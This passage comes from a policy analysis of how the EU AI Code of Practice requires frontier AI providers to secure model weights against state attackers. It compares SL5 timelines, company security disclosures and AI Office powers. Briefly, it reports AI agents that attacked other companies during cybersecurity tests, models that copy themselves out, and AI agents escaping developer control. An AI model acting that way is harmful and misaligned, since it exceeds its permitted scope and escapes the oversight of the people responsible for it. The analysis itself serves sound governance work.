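The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Chip makers must design security features into a chip before they manufacture it. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the computer's main processor for protection, and that commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. The drafters also do not yet know whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether software can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether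 long-distance links between sites can withstand state attackers.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a US government programme to make SL5 available. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* predicts that the work will take longer than Nevo expects.

| Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Developing and installing the measures needed against the strongest attackers | About five years |
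| Thiergart, May 2025 | Giving American companies the option of SL5 | Three years, ideally less |
| Nevo | A coordinated government programme to create that option | Two to three years |
| Nevo | Building full-scale SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | The option of SL5 | 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to activate |
| *AI companies are not on track* | Research and development for SL5 | About five years |

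Most of these dates fall around 2028 or 2029, but they are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests, because they come from a small group of people who know one another's work and several are targets rather than forecasts. Most companies are also starting from only SL2 or SL3, according to *AI companies are not on track*. The table also has no figure for lost research time, which may matter more to a company than the cost of buildings.

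### The argument that the Code asks for the impossible

The objection to reading the Code as covering state-sponsored attackers has three steps:

1. The Code can require only what a provider can achieve at a proportionate cost.
2. No company can, on its own, fully protect its weights against a top-priority operation by a leading state.
3. Therefore, the Code cannot require providers to defend against states.

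The first step is broadly right, since the Code includes a principle of proportionality. But EU law makes it hard to plead impossibility. When the Commission orders a government to recover illegal state aid, the government can defend a failure to do so only by showing that recovery is absolutely impossible. Difficulty or expense is not enough, and the government must raise the problem with the Commission and propose a solution. That rule applies to governments, but it suggests how the AI Office might treat a provider that simply declares a task impossible.

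The second step was true in 2024. It probably still holds for a model that serves the public over the internet, because RAND's new design would not suit most such services. The step also depends on the words "fully", "top-priority" and "on its own", which the conclusion omits. A company that cannot stop 1,000 people with a billion dollars may still be able to stop 100 people with ten million. So the argument shows at most that the Code cannot require providers to guarantee protection against OC5.

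A better version of the objection is that the Code would reward dishonesty. A company that honestly expects an OC5 operation and names it in its Security Goal would be in breach from the first day, because Measure 6.2 requires measures that meet the goal, which it could not provide. A company that claimed not to expect such an attack would avoid this breach.

The company can avoid much of this problem by committing to defend only against state groups up to OC4 and reporting the risk from OC5 in its risk assessment. It would still have to show there that the risk is acceptable.

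### Why partial protection is worth having

Partial protection matters because defences can be layered. Suppose an attacker makes ten separate attempts, with a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent.

| Layers | RAND level with this number | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SL3 | 25% | 94% |
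| 4 | SL4 | 6% | 48% |
| 8 | SL5 | 0.4% | 4% |

The 50 percent figure is invented, and real layers are rarely fully independent, because one well-placed insider may get past several. A company that notices the first attempt can also make the next one harder. Still, four layers protect much better than two, even though they do not guarantee safety. Repeated attempts matter especially with states, which can keep trying for years.

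Not every company needs SL5. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo said that even a huge government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable rival with its own AI project, such as China. Proportionality also supports this conclusion, because it ties the cost of protection to the risk of the particular model.

A provider can also build up its protection in stages. For example, its Security Goal could cover OC3 attackers during early training and OC4 attackers once the model reaches a dangerous tier of capability. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a similar approach for a security standard, which would start with current best practice and later reach levels that can stop sophisticated state attackers.

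However, Measure 6.2 ties these stages to the model's capabilities, so a provider cannot set them to suit its construction schedule. If a model becomes dangerous in 2027 and the secure building opens in 2029, the provider cannot use staging to excuse the two-year gap. RAND advises companies that need to climb several security levels quickly to start the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones. A provider that forecasts a large increase in capabilities should therefore order special hardware before it needs it.

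### Holding back a model that a company cannot protect

Commitment 4 requires a provider not to go ahead with a model if it cannot make the risk of theft acceptable. A provider that cannot adequately protect a model can therefore still comply with the Code, though it may have to give up revenue.

Withholding a model makes its weights easier to protect, though it does not protect them by itself. A model that serves millions of customers needs an internet connection, while one that only a few researchers use can stay on an isolated network. Most of the SL5 draft deals with such limited use. If protecting the weights is too difficult even on an isolated network, the company can still halt training or delete them.

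Nevo also suggests that small government-backed pilot facilities for running models could serve as emergency storage for a model that turns out after training to be more dangerous than its developer expected. A company could not count on a place in one unless it had arranged this in advance.

Holding back a model is costly, and the company may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Holding it back may also achieve little if a rival soon sells a similar model with weaker security. Nevo thinks companies invest too little in security partly because of this competition and partly because they suffer only some of the harm from a theft. A common legal duty reduces the competitive pressure, because every provider in the EU market would face the same cost, but it would not apply to companies that sell only elsewhere.

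A company could also keep a powerful model for its own research and still profit from it. Thiergart and colleagues design SL5 mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research. They expect a model's value at that stage to come increasingly from work inside the company rather than from sales. A state would then have more reason to steal the model, even if the company never released it.

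### Who should do the work

The researchers who want SL5 mostly agree that companies cannot achieve it without government help, but disagree about how much of the work governments should take over. Nevo wants the largest government role, in which the government would own the full-scale SL5 data centres and run them in partnership with companies, as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Agencies such as the NSA would carry out simulated attacks every three months and share secret intelligence about threats.

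The Task Force leaves more to companies. Its draft includes five levels of staff vetting and a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. But a private employer can use only information it can lawfully obtain, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to vet staff well enough. IAPS mainly calls on governments to fund neglected research, for example on protecting AI chips from attackers who read their physical signals.

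Governments have their own reasons to help. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that China's military would probably use stolen models. The American standards body NIST has also begun work on guidelines for AI data centres. Its draft analyses the threats the guidelines must address, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

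The companies' position is less clear. The Task Force thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for contributing to the draft, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement shows that the companies take the problem seriously enough to lend senior staff, but it does not commit either company to building an SL5 facility.

Governments know more than companies about state attackers, but their help does not guarantee safety, because those attackers regularly get into government networks too. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates to widely used software. In the interview, Nevo said that they then chose more than 200 organisations to spy on, including the Pentagon and NATO, and went undetected for about 14 months.

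Needing government help does not fully excuse a provider from the duty. A provider can ask its government for threat briefings, and it can reduce the number of people with access to the weights on its own. If the government refuses to help, the provider has a stronger case that a particular measure was not feasible. It should then be able to show the AI Office what it asked for and what it did instead.

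### A European regulator and American providers

Many of the leading providers are American, so the US government is better placed to help them than the EU, which supervises them under the AI Act. The AI Office can demand adequate security from an American company as a condition of selling in Europe, but it cannot order the NSA to test the company's defences or give the company's staff security clearances. Nevo's plan is explicitly about American security, and an American agency might share intelligence with a company on condition that the company not pass it to foreign regulators.

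The AI Office might therefore see only the results of the most important security work. If a company moved its weights into a data centre owned by the US government, European officials would probably have little chance of inspecting the site. The provider would still be responsible under Article 55, but it would have to justify security measures that it did not fully control and could not fully describe.

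A French company such as Mistral would have to turn to the French authorities, and a company in a small member state may get much less help from its government. Vetting staff could also be harder in the EU, where the General Data Protection Regulation lets a private employer process criminal records only if EU or national law authorises it. Nevo thinks that even in the United States, strict screening of AI staff may require changes to employment law.

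If proportionality depended on the government help each company can get, the AI Office would have to accept weaker protection from a provider with a less capable government. That seems wrong, because a stolen model is equally dangerous wherever it came from. It is more sensible to set the standard by the model's risk and let providers decide how to meet it, including by renting space in another country's secure facility. A small provider that cannot afford this can still build less dangerous models.

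### When the attacker is the provider's own government

A foreign state would usually try to steal the weights in secret, but a provider's own government may not need secrecy. RAND gives the example of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND also describes how American border officers pressured a NASA employee into letting them search his work phone when he returned from Chile.

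Many SL5 measures work less well against this kind of attacker. In the Task Force's design, each enclave is in a single building, which makes it easier to guard but also lets one government seize everything in it. A government that helps vet the staff and test the defences will know where the weaknesses are. Even suppliers in a neutral country can be a risk. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to read other countries' messages for decades.

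A company can reduce this risk by dividing the encryption keys among people in several countries, so that no single government can force the staff under its control to decrypt a stored copy. RAND's SL5 benchmark also includes keys that nobody can recover once they are lost, so destroying a key would make the stored copies useless. But destroying a key does not protect weights that are in use at the time, and doing so to obstruct an official seizure could be a crime. A reasonable rule would not require employees to resist armed soldiers.

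These measures also conflict with protection against foreign states. A company that distrusts its own government might refuse the briefings, clearances and tests that would help it keep out a rival state's intelligence service. For most providers, refusing would do more harm than good, because theft by a foreign state seems more likely than a raid by their own government. A provider in a country with a record of using its security services against domestic companies could reasonably refuse.

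A Security Goal can treat secret and open attacks by the provider's own government differently. The provider can defend against secret hacking by its government as it would against equally capable foreign hackers. It can do little once the government uses soldiers or legal force, so it should treat that possibility as a remaining risk and consider it when choosing where to train the model and store the weights.

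## What AI companies declare and what the AI Office can check

On the best reading of the Code, a provider of a leading model must name state hackers in its Security Goal. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies do this. The Code requires each Signatory to describe its goal to the AI Office in its Model Report, but not to publish the goal. The public sees shorter documents, in which companies describe their security in general terms and sometimes mention the attackers they aim to defend against.

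### OpenAI's document for the EU

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and OpenAI's public summary of the Framework it has adopted under the EU's Code. The company also keeps its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

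The security section begins with what OpenAI wants to protect, such as weights, training data and customer data. It describes layers of control against network, device and personnel risks, then lists measures "to meet the goals described above", which are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the company's assets. The section names no class of attacker before the list, although "personnel risks" comes close to insiders. A reader therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI means to defend against a lone amateur, ten professionals or an intelligence service.

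This description alone would not satisfy Measure 6.1, which requires a company to specify threat actors. But it is only a summary, and the full Framework or the Model Reports may specify them.

OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, and three related standards. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II examinations, in which an auditor checks whether its controls worked over a period of time. These checks are useful, but they assess how a company manages its security, so a company could pass all of them and still be unable to stop an OC4 operation.

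The first measure on the list is more specific. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously, and limits access through multi-factor authentication, detailed logs and approval by several people. Appendix 4 does not list approval by several people, which RAND introduces at SL3. OpenAI does not specify which actions need this approval, so the measure cannot be compared further with RAND's. Still, the company may be better protected than its wording suggests.

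### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the other providers

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been more open about attackers. Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" standard describes the attackers the company wants to keep out, and Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report which attackers it could not yet stop.

| Company and document | Outside attackers | Insiders | States | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
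| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 (security overview) | No class named | "Personnel risks" | Not named | None; cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2 |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* v3.1, April 2026 (standard for misuse risks) | Well-resourced non-state attackers | Included | Not among the additions to SL2 | SL2 with additions |
| Anthropic, risk report, August 2026 (admission about its limits) | Not addressed | Protection insufficient against sophisticated insiders | Protection insufficient against advanced methods | None |

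The attackers covered by Google DeepMind's standard resemble the two classes that the Code defines. If the standard were the company's whole Security Goal, the goal would lack the Code's third class, "other expected threat actors".

Anthropic's admission raises a problem about insiders, separate from the dispute over states. The Code requires every Security Goal to cover insider threats, and most of the Code's examples, such as planted spies, are sophisticated by any ordinary standard. A company that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from its goal would therefore omit part of a required class.

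The admission does not prove that Anthropic has done this, because the company may well name all insiders in its goal and still be working on its defences. But then Measure 6.2 requires it to explain to the AI Office how its current measures meet the goal. It could argue that the Code lets providers stage their measures as models become more capable, but that would be difficult for a company that already sells some of the most capable models. It would also have to include thefts by such insiders in its risk estimate, and show under Commitment 4 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

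Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI have signed the same chapter. The goals of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ too much to infer the other four companies' goals from them.

Meta has not signed the Code, but Article 55 still applies to Meta if it provides a model with systemic risk. The AI Office could then ask Meta which attackers it defends against, and Meta could not rely on the Code to answer.

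*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading companies' voluntary commitments with the security and safety measures in the third draft of the Code. It appeared on 11 July 2025, one day after the Commission published the final text. The third draft required RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, so a company that matched the draft on security in 2025 met a different standard from the one that applies now.

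### METR's example of a Framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is an outside organisation's example of how a company could put the Code into practice. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and updated it in August and November 2025. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent METR's recommendations.

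METR reads Measure 1.1, which governs what goes into a Framework, as requiring a description of how the company will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. On that reading, a Framework should explain how the company sets and meets its Security Goal, and a company that mentions the attackers it defends against only in its Model Reports would fall short. This reading is plausible because Measure 1.1 calls for a high-level description of the company's processes for reducing systemic risk, which include security.

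The August version requires SL3 before a company develops a model that reaches its risk tier for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or automated AI research. METR describes SL3 as enough to prevent theft by "most malicious attackers". For automated research, the August version allows SL3 "or higher" and adds protection against insiders, including a model that copies itself out.

But one of METR's sample risk scenarios is the theft of a model by "a top state cyberattacker", who then uses it to speed up dangerous AI research. RAND did not design SL3 to stop such an attacker. A company that copied the example would therefore include this attacker in its risk assessment but have no protections designed to stop the theft. The Code would require the company to do more or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. METR does warn that its sample measures may be insufficient for their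 tiers.

A company that copied the example would also be promising to protect almost every model it has, including weaker ones that the Code exempts. The Code exempts a model that is inferior to at least one downloadable model, but METR applies the security requirement to models "not inferior to" at least one such model. A closed model that is better than a poor open model but worse than the best one is therefore exempt under the Code. METR's wording, read literally, covers it because it is not inferior to the poor one. METR probably meant to restate the Code's rule.

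### What the AI Office sees and the public does not

Under the Code, the AI Office receives much more information than the public does. A Signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove details that would weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
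| Framework | Full version, within five business days of adoption or update | Summary, where necessary |
| Security Goal | In each Model Report | Only if the company chooses to publish it |
| Security measures | All measures, and how they meet the goal | High-level description |
| Serious incidents | Reports from the company, with deadlines | Whatever the company or the press reveals |
| Answers to formal requests | Yes | No |

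Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a company's exact defences, or the specific attacks they fail to stop, would help attackers. Naming the classes of attacker that its security goal covers reveals much less. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published this kind of information, so a company could hardly claim that doing so is always too dangerous.

The AI Office also learns of some incidents before they become public. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the disclosures. However, Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging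 Face, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

Officials can receive more information and still find it hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, found that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks, so their methods, baselines and formats differ. Security Goals probably have the same problem. If one company names "advanced threats", another names RAND's SL3 and a third copies the Code's definitions, officials have to work out whether the three mean the same attackers.

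### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its main tools follow one another in a rough order:

- **Requests for information (Article 91).** It can ask for the documents a provider has to keep under the Act and anything else it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, it can test the model itself.
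- **Measures (Article 93).** It can ask a provider to take particular steps, and as a last resort to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines (Article 101).** It can impose up to EUR 15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The fines of up to 7 percent mentioned in some press reports apply to other violations of the Act. Three percent exceeds EUR 15 million once a company's turnover passes EUR 500 million, and a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 600 million. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, so a fine alone would not persuade a company to build them, but losing the right to sell its model in the EU might.

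Requests for information are probably the most useful tool for checking a Security Goal. Testing a model can show how much damage a thief could do with it, and so whether a state might want it. Testing reveals little about whether a thief could steal the model, because that depends on the company's networks, buildings and staff. To judge these, the AI Office can ask for the results of the company's own simulated attacks or for outside reviewers' reports.

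The EU is still building its technical capacity. According to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential*, the Commission expects a new facility to evaluate advanced models' cyber abilities to start work in 2027. It could help show when a model has become attractive to states.

The AI Office has sources of information besides what AI companies tell it. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. The whistleblower tool could matter most for security, because an engineer may know that the defences described in a Model Report have not been implemented.

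### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Two days later Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late.)

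Some requests to developers of the most advanced models concerned security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether companies had good cybersecurity and physical protection to prevent "humans or AI" from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release.

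Virkkunen's description matches the Code's idea that AI systems can be attackers, but it includes no measure of how strong the attackers are and does not mention states. The Commission has not published the questions, so outsiders do not know whether it asked companies for their Security Goals.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. A company that received no request may already have explained its security informally. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

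The other requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. In October, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the news site Arab48, reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. This probably mixes the two groups, since Mätzler reports that only providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty.

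Also in October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their models. Neither this request nor the August ones mean that the Commission has found a violation.

Euractiv reports that companies must answer the August letters, despite the title "Simple request for information", but that they risk a fine for not answering only after the Commission has sent another request. According to Mondaq, a company that answers risks a fine if its information is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

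These rules make a false answer riskier than a vague one. A company that describes its goal as "protecting critical assets from unauthorised access" has made no false statement, even if its security could not stop ten professionals. The AI Office can deal with this by asking narrower questions, such as which attackers a company expects besides the Code's two defined classes, and what evidence it used to rule out others. Those questions are much harder to answer vaguely, and "incomplete" answers can also lead to fines.

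### Guidance from the Taskforce and the Commission

The Signatory Taskforce could clarify the phrase "other expected threat actors", but its recent safety work has covered other subjects. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, it discussed safety, systemic risk and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office explained how data on a model's actual use can help in assessing its risks.

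The AI Office also limits "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its model by how much danger it adds to what is already on the market. Companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This is indirectly relevant to Security Goals, because a company might argue that it need not guard its weights against states when a competitor's similar model is easier to steal. If the AI Office applied the same strictness to that argument, the company would need strong evidence about its competitor's model and security, which it would rarely have.

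The Commission has shown that it can clarify vague parts of the Code in detail. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for risk. The study considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, a principle of EU law that favours readings that give a rule practical effect. It includes priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

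The same method would suit Measure 6.1. *Effet utile* would count against reading "other expected threat actors" as never adding anyone to the list, and proportionality against reading the measure as requiring the smallest provider to prepare for the strongest intelligence service. Together, these principles support a duty that depends on what a provider's models can do.

### A Security Goal that names only the two defined classes

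Suppose a company has one of the most capable closed models and writes this goal:

> Our security protects our models' weights against non-state external threats and insider threats, as the Code defines them. We have taken into account the current and expected capabilities of our models.

This goal covers the attackers that the Code defines, but it does not comply with Measure 6.1 because it leaves out the third required class. The company could argue that it expects no other attackers. That argument is not credible for a leading model, given the suspected Chinese attempt to hack OpenAI's staff and the break-ins by state hackers at large technology companies.

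The goal has a gap even if the Code does not cover states. A criminal gang that spends EUR 5 million on one theft does not clearly fit either defined class of attacker. Neither does an AI agent that leaves a test at one company and attacks another, which every provider has known is possible since July 2026.

The sentence about capabilities adds little, because the company could write it about any model. It may technically satisfy the measure, which only requires the company to take capabilities into account. But the AI Office could reasonably ask what would have been different for a weaker model.

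A provider of a much weaker model might be able to use this goal if it also stated that it expects no other attackers and gave convincing reasons.

### A Security Goal that adds states above a threshold

The company could write this instead:

> We protect our models' weights against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and EUR 1 million, whoever they work for. We also protect them against insider threats as the Code defines them, including people whom a state has placed or recruited, and against AI agents that have escaped another developer's control. Once one of our models can carry out complete cyberattacks on reasonably hardened targets without human help, or once we cannot rule this out, we also protect the weights against state operations comparable to 100 experienced people with a year and EUR 10 million. We prepare for these operations as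 soon as we forecast such a model within two years. Our security goal does not cover the top-priority operations of the strongest states, and we assess that risk separately.

| Requirement in Measure 6.1 | Two defined classes only | With states above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state external threats | Named | Named |
| Insider threats | Named | Named |
| Other expected threat actors | None | States and AI agents |
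| Current and expected capabilities | Mentioned, with no visible effect | Decide when protection has to increase |

This goal complies, provided the threshold is in the right place. It comes from the second of three cyber-risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that can automate whole attacks on such targets. The third tier covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by themselves. Waiting for that tier would probably be too late. GTG-1002, the group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, was already using Claude for hacking in September 2025, well before any model completed AISI's simulated attack. States therefore wanted leading models before those models could carry out a whole attack alone.

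The words "cannot rule this out" cover cases where tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise, even without direct evidence. If a goal left out this precaution, a company could delay protection because its tests were inconclusive.

A threshold for hacking alone is too narrow, however, because a government could also be interested in a model that is weak at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. The company should add a similar threshold for each main risk in its Framework, and a separate trigger for facts unrelated to capability, such as finding a foreign intelligence service in its network.

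The two years of preparation may also be too short for defences that depend on new buildings or chips. Measure 6.1 does not set a preparation period, but if the model crosses the threshold before the defences are ready, the company would have to hold it back.

The exclusion of the strongest state operations is acceptable as long as the company can explain why it does not expect them.

The AI Office can now test the defences of the company with the better goal against a much stronger attacker, so that company faces a harder test than the one that named only two classes of attacker. Competitors and the public usually cannot see this difference, so it is up to the AI Office to compare the goals and send the weaker one back with questions.
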